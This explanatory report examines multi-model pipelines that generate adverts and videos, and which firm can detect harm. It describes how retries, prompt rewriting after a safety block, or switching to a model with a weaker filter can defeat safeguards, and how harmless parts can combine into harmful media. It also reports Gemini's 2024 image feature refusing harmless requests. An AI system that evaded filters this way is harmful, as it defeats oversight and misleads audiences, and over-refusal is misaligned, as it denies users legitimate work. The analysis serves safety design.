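# Orchestrating specialised generative models for composite media, and where responsibility for safety lies

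## Component models, orchestrating layers and the firms behind them

Software that directs several generative AI models now produces many adverts, short films and illustrated stories. One model writes the script, another makes the pictures, others produce the voice and the moving images, and editing software joins the results into one work. Engineers call this way of directing models orchestration. The models often come from different firms, and the software that directs them may come from another. When the finished work deceives or injures someone, it is not obvious which firm should have prevented the harm.

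The difference between a model and a system matters for safety. A model is a set of trained weights, the numbers set by training, which turn an input into an output, such as a sentence into a picture. A system is the model plus everything around it: the standing instructions sent with each request (prompts), the filters, any tools such as web search, and the interface people use. For example, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the official description of Google's video model, the weights take in text, images, audio and video and produce video with sound. Google then added filters and a digital watermark. The model can also change the words a person speaks in an existing video, but Google restricted that capability in the system it launched while it worked out how to offer it safely.

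A single system can also contain many models. Engineers call this a compound AI system. *Genflow Ad Studio* (Das, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for specialised generative models that work together with search, conventional software and automatic checks.

Suppose a manufacturer wants a 30-second advert for a kettle. A language model writes a script with four shots and a short voice-over. An image model makes a still for each shot, a speech model reads the voice-over aloud, and a video model turns each still into a moving clip. These four models are the component models. The orchestrating layer is the software that sends the script to the image model, passes the stills to the video model, checks what comes back and joins the clips to the voice. The finished advert is the composite output.

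The joining is necessary because video models make short clips. *StudioBench* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models direct film-making, used a video model that produces segments of five or eight seconds, so the kettle advert would need at least four segments. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced the newest version of Google's model in November. It makes clips of up to 15 seconds, so the advert would need two. Most films also need other kinds of model. The StudioBench toolbox has separate models for still pictures, picture editing, speech, music, sound effects and matching lips to speech.

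### Three ways to arrange the work

A developer could build the kettle advert with a fixed workflow, writing down the sequence of steps in advance for the software to follow on every request. *ORCHESTRA* (Bellver-Soler, Ramos-Varela and colleagues, 2026) describes a museum guide of this kind, which answers visitors' spoken questions. It runs through eight steps in order, with one safety check before the language model answers and another after. A fixed workflow does not skip mandatory steps, and its logs show which step produced a fault. Until somebody rewrites the code, though, it responds poorly to requests that do not fit the sequence.

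The alternative is to give a language model the brief and a set of tools and let it choose the steps as it goes. Developers usually call such a model an agent. Xu and colleagues gave seven language models 33 tools and 160 film briefs, with no template for how to make a film. Of 1,120 attempts, 1,063 produced a finished film. The models worked in broadly similar ways, making still pictures before video in 70% to 97% of runs, depending on the model. They differed a great deal in other respects. One model reviewed its film and then exported a new version in 77% of runs, while others never did.

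That variation worries people who need certain steps to happen every time. Bellver-Soler and colleagues argue that a language model with complete freedom may skip a tool that a human designer would consider necessary, such as a safety filter. They are defending their own design, and the StudioBench figures concern editing habits rather than safety checks. Still, the figures show that the same tools and instructions can lead to quite different sequences of work.

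Plenty of software falls between the two. In the museum guide, the language model picks tools, but only within one of the eight steps. *GenRouter* (2026) describes software that reads each image request and then selects from a set of ready-made workflows and image generators.

A third possibility is a single model that generates several media itself. Gemini Omni Flash does this, and so does H3, a video model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Given a prompt about a kettle, H3 generates the picture of the steam and the sound of the whistle together. This is not orchestration, because no software plans the job and no model passes its output to another. There is also no separate soundtrack to inspect before it is combined with the picture.

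Such a model can still be one part of a larger pipeline. H3 made all the generated video in StudioBench, with its own sound, and the directing language model could then mix in narration and music from other models. A product that looks like one model to the customer may also contain a small pipeline. According to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking*, MiniMax has a separate module that translates prompts and reference material into a structured format for H3.

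### From HuggingGPT to present practice

In March 2023, *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration of a language model directing other models. It used ChatGPT to coordinate models on Hugging Face, a public website where developers share them. ChatGPT first broke the user's request into tasks and noted which tasks depended on which. It then chose a model for each task, the software ran the chosen models, and ChatGPT wrote a reply from the results. In one example, the user asks for a picture of a girl reading a book, in the same pose as a figure in an existing picture. One model extracts the pose, and another draws the girl from the pose and the text.

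To choose models, HuggingGPT kept only those of the right type for the task, ranked them by downloads, and showed ChatGPT the descriptions of the most popular ones. Shen and colleagues took downloads as a rough sign of quality. A developer who had uploaded a model to Hugging Face could therefore become a supplier to another system without making any agreement with the system's builder.

HuggingGPT planned all its tasks before running any of them. The language models in StudioBench can look at each clip, discard it and try again, and they produce films of one to three minutes. Other projects give different jobs to several language models. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) describes a video editor in which one agent arranges the clips and another criticises the result, and a system that turns a scientific paper into a recorded talk with slides,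 subtitles, speech and a talking head. As with HuggingGPT, developers can still replace one component model with another where the orchestrating layer reaches its models through interfaces.

### Who does what

Up to five parties handle the kettle advert. The component maker trains a model and supplies it. A hosting service runs models on its own computers and charges others for using them. The integrator builds the orchestrating layer and offers or runs the whole system. A professional user, such as an advertising agency or the kettle firm's marketing department, supplies the brief and decides to release the result. A publishing platform then shows it to the public. (The EU's AI Act sorts firms differently, into providers and deployers.)

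Real supply chains look much like this. On its *Gemini Omni Flash* page, Layer, a creative platform used by game studios, offers Google's video model inside its own product. Google is the component maker, Layer is the integrator, and the game studio is the professional user.

One customer can rely on models from many makers. fal's *State of Generative Media* (2026) reports that enterprise production deployments use a median of 14 different models. fal is a hosting service that advertises one interface to hundreds of models (*What is Generative Media?*), so it benefits when customers need many of them. Li and Moore (2026) repeat the figure in *The State of Generative Media 2026*, but they write for a venture capital firm and call fal "our friends", so they are not an independent check. The figure also covers whole deployments, and a company may use 14 models across different jobs but only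 four for any one advert.

fal drew a further conclusion, that the belief in single "omni models" for every generative task had proved incorrect. That was in February 2026, and in May Google launched Gemini Omni. Google has not given up on specialised models, though. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, its list of current models, shows updates in September and October 2026 for separate speech and image models.

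The five parties are roles, and a firm can have more than one. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used news articles, press releases and company blogs to trace links among roughly 9,700 organisations. They call a firm upstream when it supplies something that another firm's AI work depends on, and downstream when it is the one being supplied. Many firms are both. OpenAI, for instance, does research, supplies models to other companies and runs its own chatbot. Cen and colleagues warn that responsibility becomes fragmented when many organisations produce a system together.

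Google fills almost every role. It trained Gemini Omni Flash and, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview*, offers developers a later version as a hosted service. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* announced the model's availability in the Gemini app, Google's Flow tool and YouTube Shorts, where Google is also the publishing platform. The only remaining role is professional user, which Google would also fill if its marketing staff made an advert with the model. *AgenticGen* (2026) describes a similar concentration in an advertising system built on TikTok's creative practice. The system generates clips with models such as ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and does its final rendering with CapCut, which the paper counts among its internal tools.

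A team at the University of Central Florida covers far less of the chain. For *AdProducer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built only the agent that plans an advert. It researches a product on the web, chooses reference pictures and writes a shot-by-shot plan, which it passes to a video model that the team neither made nor altered. They trained the agent with MiniMax's H3 as the video model and later swapped in Google's Veo 3.1 without retraining the agent. In the terms used here, the team is an integrator and also the maker of one component, the planning model, which they trained from an existing language model and released.

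Their results show that an integrator can greatly affect the quality of adverts from someone else's video model by planning them, without changing the model. On a 100-point score for showing the product correctly and selling it well, H3's adverts rose from 17.3 with a plain brief to 51.3 with the agent's plan, and Veo's rose from 28.0 to 35.9. H3's gain probably overstates the agent's benefit, since the team had used the same score as part of its training signal. But a separate AI judge and human raters also preferred the planned adverts.

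### Access through an interface or by download

A component maker can supply a model by keeping the weights on its own servers and selling access through an API. The integrator's software sends a prompt and receives a file. Every request passes through the supplier's servers, so the supplier can filter and log requests, change the model or close the customer's account.

Or the maker can publish the weights for anyone to download. The integrator then runs the model on its own machines, and the maker sees neither the prompts nor the results. The integrator can also fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on material the integrator chooses. Li and Moore say this is the main reason businesses are moving towards open models: a company that needs its product or characters to look the same in thousands of pictures wants to train on its own data, and closed interfaces generally allow that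 only within narrow limits, if at all.

H3 is available in both forms. MiniMax said when it announced the model that it planned to release the weights within days, and vLLM's *MiniMax H3* now gives instructions for running them on four graphics processors. However, The Decoder reports that MiniMax kept back the module that prepares prompts and another that produces high-resolution video. The licence also allows commercial use only by companies with less than $20 million in revenue. A maker can therefore keep considerable control over a model described as "open". Unlike a filter, which can stop a request before any video exists, a licence gives the maker grounds for complaint afterwards.

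However, a hosting service can offer an open model through its own interface. FLUX.1 dev, an open image model from Black Forest Labs, is among the models that customers of the hosting service fal use most. Those customers' prompts go to fal, which can filter them.

### Guard models and their errors

Filters of this kind often rely on a guard model, which judges whether a request or an output breaks a safety policy. The museum guide runs one, Llama Guard 3, on the visitor's question and then on the answer. Two measures of how well a guard model works are recall, the share of harmful items it flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags.

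In a set of 1,000 requests, 20 might be harmful and 980 harmless. If the guard flags 18 of the 20 harmful requests, its recall is 90%. If it also flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones, its false-positive rate is 5%. Even at that rate, 49 of the 67 flagged requests are harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common. Most guards give a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which the software blocks an item. A stricter threshold blocks more harmful items but also more harmless ones.

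Orchestration compounds the second kind of error. The kettle advert has ten parts: a script, four stills, a voice-over and four clips. If the integrator checks each part with a guard whose false-positive rate is 5%, and the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless advert passes all ten checks is 0.95^10, or about 60%. About four in ten harmless adverts would therefore trigger at least one false alarm. In practice the real share would be somewhat lower, because four pictures of the same kettle look alike and errors on them would tend to coincide. Even so, an integrator who checks every part has a reason to relax the threshold, which lowers recall.

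## How an orchestrating layer plans, calls and assembles

An integrator who checks every part of a composite work must also decide what happens when a part fails. Genflow Ad Studio, an advertising system, makes the part again. Das and colleagues, all at Google, demonstrated it at a conference in May 2026. It uses Google's own models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the language model, Nano Banana 2 for still pictures and Veo for video.

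### From a website to a finished advert

For the kettle advert, the user would enter the manufacturer's web address, upload a photograph of the kettle and state the aim of the campaign. The software downloads the site's pages and style sheets, and Gemini extracts the company's brand rules from them. Das and colleagues explain that Gemini has to enter these rules in a typed schema, a form in which each field accepts only one kind of value. There are fields for approved colours (as exact codes), typefaces, tone of voice and visual clichés to avoid. Ordinary program code reads the form later and would fail if Gemini answered in loose prose. The script has to follow a fixed format for the same reason, and 99.3% of Gemini's scripts followed it.

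Nano Banana 2 then generates a better version of the user's photograph, with even lighting and a clean background. Das and colleagues include this step because video models magnify flaws in the pictures they start from. But the reference picture is now a generated one. If Nano Banana 2 gave the kettle a slightly longer spout, and later checks used the new picture as their standard, they would not catch the change.

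Gemini next writes the script scene by scene, with a camera angle, focal length, lighting and movement for each. Veo turns the script into video. Its clips last eight seconds at most, according to Google Cloud, so it has to make the advert in separate pieces and may draw a slightly different kettle in each. To prevent this, the software gives Veo the last frame of the first scene as the opening frame of the second, along with the second scene's written instructions. This technique is known as state passing.

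Mistakes can carry over the same way. If the handle has vanished by the end of the first scene, the second scene starts with a kettle that has no handle. Genflow guards against this by checking each scene before accepting it. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness*, a survey by Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), describes a more cautious system called GroundShot. It checks frames before storing them as references, and it first generates the shots that will be most useful as references, even if they come late in the story.

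Two agents, both models that can interpret images as well as text, check each Genflow scene at the same time. The "Director Agent" checks that the movement is smooth and that the camera work follows the script. The "Brand Safety Agent" checks for garbled lettering, a distorted product and colours that break the brand rules.

"Safety" here means safety for the brand. Neither agent is assigned to check whether the advert exaggerates how fast the kettle boils, or whether the person holding it looks like a celebrity who never agreed to appear. A company could list harmful imagery among the things to avoid, but Genflow takes its rules from the company's website, where few companies publish such a list.

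If both agents approve, the software keeps the scene. Otherwise, another agent, the "Orchestrator", collects the criticisms and writes a corrective prompt that tells Veo what to avoid. Veo then remakes the scene, and the cycle repeats until the scene passes or the software reaches its retry limit.

### What the Genflow evaluation measured

Das and colleagues compared Genflow with a single unchecked attempt in 100 tests. Half the tests were simple, with a still camera, one product and a clear background. The other half had fast movement, changing light, dense lettering or objects passing in front of the product. Overall, usable output rose from 42% with the single attempt to 89% with Genflow.

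| | Simple, single attempt | Simple, Genflow | Complex, single attempt | Complex, Genflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable output | 72% | 98.4% | 12% | 80% |
| Average time | 8.2 seconds | 21.4 seconds | 9.4 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Average computing cost | $0.003 | $0.030 | $0.003 | $0.044 |

Of the 58 single attempts that failed, Genflow recovered 47. It fixed both badly composed shots, 11 of 12 clips with wrong colours or brand assets, 15 of 18 with garbled lettering, and 19 of 26 with objects that changed shape or other visual faults. Most of the 11 remaining failures involved something, such as a hand, covering a brightly lit, branded surface. The checking agents identified these faults correctly, but rewording the prompt did not get Veo to fix them. An integrator that cannot alter a component model can only prompt it again, try another model or discard the clip.

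The improvement is large enough that it is probably real, but the exact figures deserve some caution. The 98.4% cannot be a count of passes in 50 tests, since 49 passes would be 98% and 50 would be 100%. The scores also came from an AI judge of the same general kind as the checking agents, although it had no access to their discussion. People reviewed only 25 videos. Three expert reviewers' scores correlated with the judge's at 0.84, so they tended to prefer the same videos as the judge but may have disagreed about which were good enough to release.

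Genflow's costs look too low to include generating the video. *Beyond End-to-End Video Models* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a price list in which the cheapest commercial video model costs at least $0.05 for five seconds. Genflow's figures probably cover only the language-model calls. If so, each retry would cost much more than the table shows.

### Lessons drawn by code

Yan and colleagues compiled those prices to argue for a different kind of pipeline. Their system, LASEV, makes teaching videos for the Chinese technology company Baidu. Video models are a poor fit for this work because they predict what a picture should look like, and an equation that looks nearly right is still wrong. In LASEV, language models write the lesson and the code for its drawings, and conventional animation software draws exactly what the code specifies.

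One of the paper's examples is a school problem in which a class of 46 fills ten boats, some with six seats and some with four. If all ten boats were small, they would hold 40 pupils, leaving six without seats. Each large boat holds two more than a small one, so there are three large boats and seven small ones. An orchestrating agent reads the problem and assigns the reasoning to a "Solution Agent". The orchestrator decides that animation would help, so it calls an "Illustration Agent" for the drawing code, and a "Narration Agent" writes the words for a synthetic voice to speak.

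Yan and colleagues write the resulting script as S = (P, N, A). P is the content (the solution and the drawing code), and N is the narration. A, which only the orchestrating agent writes, is the set of rules for joining them, such as which sentence goes with which drawing and how long each drawing stays on screen.

LASEV applies up to three kinds of check to each piece of work before using it. A language model checks the reasoning against a marking guide, the software runs the drawing code to see whether it works, and fixed rules test for the correct format and required terms. A piece that fails goes back to the agent that wrote it, up to three times. Text and code are easier to check than video, but Fan and colleagues point out that code can run without errors and still draw an incorrect explanation.

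Qualified teachers or other subject experts then scored the videos. They judged 96% of the middle-school mathematics videos fit to publish and 58% perfect, compared with 92% and 4% for elementary Chinese. With a single agent, only 50% of the mathematics videos and 42% of the Chinese videos were fit to publish, although GPT-4o alone reached 86% in mathematics with a carefully improved prompt. When Yan and colleagues removed the test that runs the code, the share of mathematics videos fit to publish fell from 96% to 60%.

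With the fixed rules for correction, more of the Chinese lessons were fit to publish, but only 4% were perfect, compared with 10% without the rules. Yan and colleagues explain that the extra revisions rescued borderline lessons but occasionally left clumsy phrasing in good ones.

The other 4% of mathematics videos contained a wrong solution or a misreading of the problem. One error was a false statement about the angles in a geometry proof. Yan and colleagues attribute such errors to DeepSeek-R1, the system's underlying language model. If the same model also checks the reasoning, it may well fail to detect its own errors. LASEV can make more than a million videos a day, for at most $0.07 each and with no human editing. At that volume, a 4% error rate would mean about 40,000 videos with errors a day.

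### Rewriting prompts

In both systems, another model writes the instructions for most component models, and the user may never see those instructions. A forum post about a similar Gemini pipeline, *The Brand Consistency*, presents this as a convenience. When a picture breaks the brand rules, an "Optimizer" rewrites the prompt instead of asking the user to try again.

Rewriting can make a request safer. For example, an integrator could have its software remove a celebrity's name or specify that everyone in the picture is an adult. Rewriting can also add something the user never asked for. *BrandFusion* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to do this, in which an advertiser pays the video service to insert its product into users' videos.

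In their example, a user asks for a woman walking her dog in a city park on a sunny afternoon. One agent selects BMW as a suitable brand, another plans how to include it, and a third rewrites the prompt so that the woman is parking her BMW in the park. A critic agent rejects that version because it changes the story and looks unnatural. In the next version, the woman walks her dog as the user asked, and a BMW is parked beside the pavement. A fifth agent records what worked so that it can be used again.

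Zhu and colleagues tested the method with 18 well-known brands and 270 combinations of brand and prompt. An AI judge found the brand in 95% of the videos from Veo 3, 91% from Sora 2 and 88% from Kling 2.1. The videos also scored higher than those from simpler methods for keeping to the original request and for how naturally the brand fitted in. The second score partly measured how little the brand intruded, so it rewarded advertising that was harder to notice.

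None of the five agents asks the user to approve the new wording. Zhu and colleagues distinguish their work from attacks that secretly corrupt a model to make it draw logos, and here the integrator does know about the placement. Whether the user and the audience know depends on what the integrator tells them. The maker of the video model probably does not know, because the model receives an ordinary prompt about a park with a car in it. If the placement turned out to be deceptive, the maker's records would not show whether the user or the integrator had asked for the BMW.

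### Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024

A well-known failure at Google shows how hard it can be to locate a fault from outside. In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini app, including images of people. About three weeks later, it withdrew the ability to generate people. Futurism's *Has Google really done its homework?* recalls that the app had produced images of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers.

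In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) admitted that some of the feature's pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive". Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes the two causes he gave. Google had tried to make sure Gemini showed a wide range of people, but this "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious" over time and refused harmless requests.

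Futurism described Google as "seemingly overcorrecting" for racial bias in earlier image generators. According to Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*, some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in the company's culture, while others saw an honest attempt that went wrong. Google's account of the two technical causes does not settle these judgements about its motives.

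Google's explanation also leaves open which layer was at fault. Thurrott quotes the company as saying that the Gemini app was separate from its underlying AI models and that the picture feature was built on an image model called Imagen 2. The tuning could have changed a model's weights, the app's standing instructions or the prompts it sent to Imagen 2. If the app had added a description of ethnicity to each request, Imagen 2 might have followed its prompts correctly, but Google did not confirm that this happened.

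The repair does not show which layer failed either, because Google changed the component model and the limits on its use together. Tom's Hardware's *Google renames its AI image generation tool to Imagen 3* reports that the feature came back about six months later with a new image model, and that it would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of minors. Because Google owned both layers, its customers did not need to know which one had failed. If Imagen 2 had belonged to another firm, the two firms would have had good reason to argue about it.

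### Splitting the job

Splitting a job into parts has safety benefits. The integrator can stop a bad script before any model draws a picture, and can replace one faulty scene without touching the rest. Each agent also has a narrower task, which may partly explain why LASEV did so much better than its single-agent version.

Each component model lacks the context of the whole work. In the kettle advert, the speech model receives a sentence about boiling time but no picture, while Veo receives a frame and some camera directions. If a component's maker runs a filter, it checks only what that model receives. A work can therefore do harm even though every request behind it looked innocent. The next section explains this problem, called composed harm.

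This can happen without anyone trying to hide anything. Suppose a user asks for an advert in which a named politician praises the kettle. The image model receives the name and may refuse. If it does draw the politician, state passing then gives the video model a frame showing the politician's face and a direction such as "the man smiles and lifts the kettle". A filter that looks for names in prompts would find none at this stage.

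Many systems also store faces and characters for use in later scenes or projects. Fan and colleagues note that current systems leave the user to decide whether the person shown has consented. They propose that permissions should stay attached to a stored face through every edited version and new project. In practice only the orchestrating layer could do this, because each component model receives the picture only once, with no information about where it came from.

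The work can be split less. Fan and colleagues describe HoloCine, a video model that generates a whole scene with several shots at once and keeps the characters consistent without outside records. The maker of such a model would see the plan for the whole scene, so its filter would have more information. But the model is limited to what it can process at one time, and records kept outside the model are easier to inspect and correct.

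### Selecting and retrying

Professionals who make AI video discard most of what they generate. *AI Video Goes Mainstream* reports that the studio Genre.ai generated 300 to 400 clips for one advert to get 15 it wanted. An orchestrating layer automates this selection, discarding distorted or offensive clips that would have reached the user after a single attempt.

Retries can weaken a safety filter. Suppose that a filter catches 90% of harmful clips, and that a certain brief makes the video model produce a harmful clip every time. A single attempt has a 10% chance of getting through. If the software makes up to three more attempts whenever the filter blocks a clip, and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that a harmful clip gets through rises to 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. The real figure would be lower if the filter recognised the same feature every time. It would be higher if each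 new prompt made the clip harder for the filter to recognise, as could happen if the software responded to a safety block the way it responds to a quality fault, by rewriting the prompt to remove whatever the check detected.

The choice of component model raises a similar problem. Some systems in the survey switch to another tool when a shot keeps failing its check. If one maker's filter blocked the shot, software that treats the block as an ordinary error could pass the job to a maker with a weaker filter. The user might have meant no harm and might never learn that a filter had blocked the shot.

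A better design would try again after a garbled logo but stop and keep a record after a safety refusal. Fan and colleagues place such decisions in what they call the harness, the software that turns a language model's proposals into actions. The harness determines which actions are allowed, how much they may cost and when the work must end. They add that the rules for deciding when a video is finished are still undeveloped.

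Selection also removes evidence, because the user receives 15 good clips and does not see the hundreds that failed. A brief that triggers many safety refusals deserves a closer look, but only the integrator can count refusals from several component makers on one job, and only if the software keeps or at least logs the rejected attempts.

### Joining the parts

When the orchestrating layer joins the parts, it matches voices to faces, orders the shots and adds on-screen text. These steps can change the meaning of the material even when every component model's output is correct. For example, a shot of cold water followed directly by a shot of boiling water suggests that the kettle boils instantly. The layer can remove this false impression at the same stage by adding a caption saying "sequence shortened".

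Where the last check happens matters a great deal. The museum guide built by Bellver-Soler and colleagues checks the text of an answer before converting it into speech, but doesn't check the resulting audio. That is reasonable for a guide that reads out facts in a standard voice. It would be a serious gap in an advert that used a copy of a real person's voice, because the use of that voice could be harmful even if the words were not.

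LASEV has the same kind of gap. Its operators can use a separate module to add a digital presenter to the finished lesson, but Yan and colleagues leave that module out of their study. Their checks cover the solution, the drawings and the narration, but not the lesson as pupils see it when a presenter is added.

Checking the finished work is the obvious remedy, but what it catches depends on the method. The pipeline in *The Brand Consistency* samples a video's frames at intervals. This takes less computation than examining every frame and probably works well for a logo that stays in view, but it could miss something that appears for half a second. Fan and colleagues observe that in automatic editing, a valid command can still cut the wrong part of the film, so a person or a program has to inspect the result.

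They also point out that a mark or record attached to a clip at one step may no longer describe it after another tool edits, retimes or combines it. Most orchestrating software already tracks which tool made which file. An integrator that kept those records could later show which step introduced a fault, which the component makers could not do from their own logs.

### What each party can see

A firm can act only on what it sees, so the arrangement of a pipeline largely determines who can notice a problem. The table below assumes that a different firm fills each role and that the integrator runs the orchestrating layer on its own servers. If the integrator sells software that customers run themselves, it may see as little as the maker of a downloaded model. A company with several roles, such as Google with Genflow, could combine the information in those rows, but only if its teams share their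 records.

When an integrator buys its pictures, speech and video through the same hosting service, all the requests for one advert pass through one account. The service could in principle reconstruct the whole job from them, although it receives them separately and may have thousands of others from the same customer.

| Party | The user's aim | The single prompt | Reference voice or photograph | The finished work | The audience |
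|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component maker, access through an interface | Only what the prompt reveals | Yes, for its own model | Yes, if its model needs one | No, unless its model makes the final version | No |
| Component maker, downloaded model | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hosting service | Only what it can infer from separate requests | Yes, for every model it runs | Yes, if a model it runs needs one | Rarely | No |
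| Integrator | The brief, which may be incomplete or untrue | Yes, for all models | Yes | Yes, until the user edits it elsewhere | Only if the user describes it |
| Professional user | Yes | Often not, after rewriting | Yes, if the user supplied it | Yes | The intended audience |
| Publishing platform | Only what the work and its description reveal | No | No | Yes | Yes |

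## Harm that arises only from the combination

Suppose a user asks for a short video about a local election. An image model makes a realistic picture of the entrance to Northgate Primary School, with a "polling station" sign by the door. A speech model reads "closed today" in a calm voice. The orchestrating layer adds a caption with the election date, and editing software joins the three.

Each part is ordinary on its own. News sites publish pictures of polling stations, shops record messages with the words "closed today", and election offices want people to know the election date. Together, the parts give Northgate's voters the impression that they cannot vote there, so some may stay at home.

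The full message needs all three parts. The picture and the caption alone would be a reminder to vote. The picture and the voice alone would be accurate on most days, since a polling station opens only for elections. With only the voice and the caption, the audience would not know which place was closed.

The video is also harmful only if it is false. If a burst pipe had closed the school that morning, the same three parts would make a useful public notice. A guard model that examined the finished video would therefore need information from outside the file about whether the school was closed.

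### Counting the harmful parts

*Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sorts harmful requests by comparing k, the number of inputs that would be harmful on their own, with |S|, the number of inputs the user supplies. Each input is a text, picture, audio clip or video.

Jiang and colleagues classify harmful requests to a single model by how many of the inputs are harmful on their own. In composed harm, every input is harmless alone, but the whole is harmful. In diluted harm, some of the inputs are harmful, but not all. In full harm, every input is harmful. The same categories can be applied to the parts of a finished video.

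| Version of the Northgate video | Harmful parts | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of the station, a voice saying "closed today", the election date | 0 of 3 | Composed |
| Same picture and date, but the voice says the polling station will be closed on election day | 1 of 3 | Diluted |
| Picture of a false closure notice, a voice reading it aloud, a caption repeating it | 3 of 3 | Full |

Whether a harm counts as arising only from the combination depends on how one divides the work. In many pipelines, a language model first writes a script that describes the picture, the spoken words and the caption. Anyone who read that script would see the whole misleading message, even though the image and speech models each receive a harmless fragment. The same video can therefore count as a combination harm for the makers of those two models, while the supplier of the language model is dealing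 with a single harmful text.

The problem in *Multi2AV-Safety* extends beyond media, and *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves it formally for AI agents. If a forbidden result requires two capabilities at once and each of two agents has only one of them, neither agent can reach the result alone, but together they can. So checking each component separately, however carefully, cannot guarantee that the whole system is safe. The proof shows that such cases can exist, but not how often they occur in practice.

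### Harm inside one part, and harm from publication

Some harms are already complete in one model's output, before it is combined with anything else. Suppose a speech model cloned the voice in the Northgate video from the town's mayor without the mayor's consent. The recording wrongs the mayor even if the words are true and nobody adds a picture. In a video with harmless pictures, this would count as diluted harm, since k = 1.

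A single picture can also contain a complete falsehood. For *False Claims, Credible Images*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 false claims about real people, places and events, then requested each one in ten formats, including a newspaper page, a phone alert and a public notice. With plainly worded prompts, four commercial image generators produced convincing pictures more than 70% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 56% for Google's Nano Banana 2 to 89% for xAI's Grok image generator.

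Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 identified every claim as false when the researchers asked them. Their makers therefore had the whole false claim in one prompt and a model that could recognise it as false, but their safeguards did not use that ability. A picture of a printed notice announcing Northgate's closure would belong in this group.

Harm within a single part can be hard to catch. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied pictures that are dangerous because of what people can do with them, such as forged records and diagrams of hazardous procedures. Eleven image generators refused an average of only 2.45% of 669 requests for such pictures. Five dedicated guard models caught between 1.6% and 44% of a sample of the harmful pictures. One of them, Llama Guard 4, caught 15% when it received only the picture and 43% when it also received the prompt.

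A truthful video can also mislead people because of where or when someone publishes it. Suppose flooding closed Northgate during last year's election, and the council made a video saying so. If someone reposts the video on the morning of this year's election, voters may believe that Northgate is closed again. No check during production could have found a fault, because the video was accurate, and nobody has changed the file since.

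Composed harm and harm from publication can overlap. If the user in the original example left out the caption and posted the video on election day, the date on the post would serve the same purpose as the caption. The publishing platform would then supply the last part of the combination, after the integrator and the component makers had completed all their checks.

Research on harmful combinations of pictures and words is older than today's video generators. Zhu, Liu and colleagues mention the Hateful Memes Challenge (2020), in which a classifier has to consider a picture and its words together to recognise hate speech, and NewsCLIPpings (2021), a collection of news pictures with misleading captions. Both test whether software can recognise a harmful combination that already exists, while newer tests check whether a generative model will produce one.

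### A starting picture and a sentence

*SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested video models that accept a starting picture and a written instruction. In its main example, a user supplies pictures of two presidential candidates and asks for a video of the two people hugging. The pictures and the instruction are harmless, but the video shows an event that never happened.

The researchers ran 392 pairs of picture and instruction through five video models. An AI judge scored each model, with higher scores meaning less safe. The averages ranged from 17.1 for Runway's Gen-3 Turbo to 44.5 for the open model CogVideoX. Gen-3 Turbo's score was low partly because the model often failed to follow instructions, including harmless ones. All five models are now old.

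Ma and colleagues then tried a text-only guard and an image-only guard. The two guards failed 80% of the time across seven of the ten categories of harm. The text guard flagged 35% of the prompts for self-harm videos but none for misinformation. This would be expected if the text of a misleading request is usually harmless without the picture.

### The Multi2AV-Safety test

Jiang and colleagues extended this kind of test to audio and video inputs. Text, pictures, audio and video can be combined in 11 ways: six pairs, four sets of three, and all four together. The 11,024 harmful requests in their test cover all 11 combinations. They comprise 1,450 requests with composed harm, 7,224 with diluted harm and 2,350 with full harm.

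The requests concern violence, sexual content, illegal activities, hate and politically sensitive material. Deceiving voters is not a separate category, so the Northgate video would fit only under politically sensitive material, if at all. The harmful aim is explicit in 6,475 requests and disguised in the other 4,549. An AI model screened the requests, then three reviewers checked in two rounds whether each input was harmful alone and whether the complete request was harmful.

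The researchers sent the requests to four generators that produce video with sound. Three are open models: LTX-2, MiniMax's H3 and daVinci-MagiHuman. The fourth is ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, a commercial service with its own safeguards. H3 has no results for text with audio, and daVinci-MagiHuman has none for any combination that includes video.

The generators made 32,592 videos. Three experts, each with at least four years in AI safety research, judged every video, and the majority verdict was used. They counted a video as harmful only if it showed the specific harm the request was meant to produce. A violent clip that missed the intended scene would not count, so the figures may understate how much objectionable material the generators produced.

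The table gives the share of requests that led to a harmful video. A refusal by Seedance counts as no harmful video.

| Inputs | Requests | LTX-2 | Seedance 2.0 | H3 | daVinci-MagiHuman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, picture | 1,849 | 87% | 37% | 77% | 81% |
| Text, audio | 1,700 | 89% | 53% | – | 70% |
| Text, video | 1,300 | 92% | 42% | 76% | – |
| Picture, audio | 1,500 | 99% | 21% | 65% | 85% |
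| Picture, video | 1,200 | 92% | 18% | 75% | – |
| Audio, video | 1,300 | 98% | 15% | 67% | – |
| Text, picture, audio | 475 | 88% | 49% | 73% | 75% |
| Text, picture, video | 325 | 85% | 48% | 79% | – |
| Text, audio, video | 375 | 84% | 66% | 81% | – |
| Picture, audio, video | 325 | 93% | 6% | 70% | – |
| All four | 675 | 89% | 36% | 80% | – |
| **All requests** | 11,024 | 92% | 34% | 73% | 79% |
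| Composed harm, two inputs | 1,200 | 85.7% | 24.3% | 61.9% | 67.0% |
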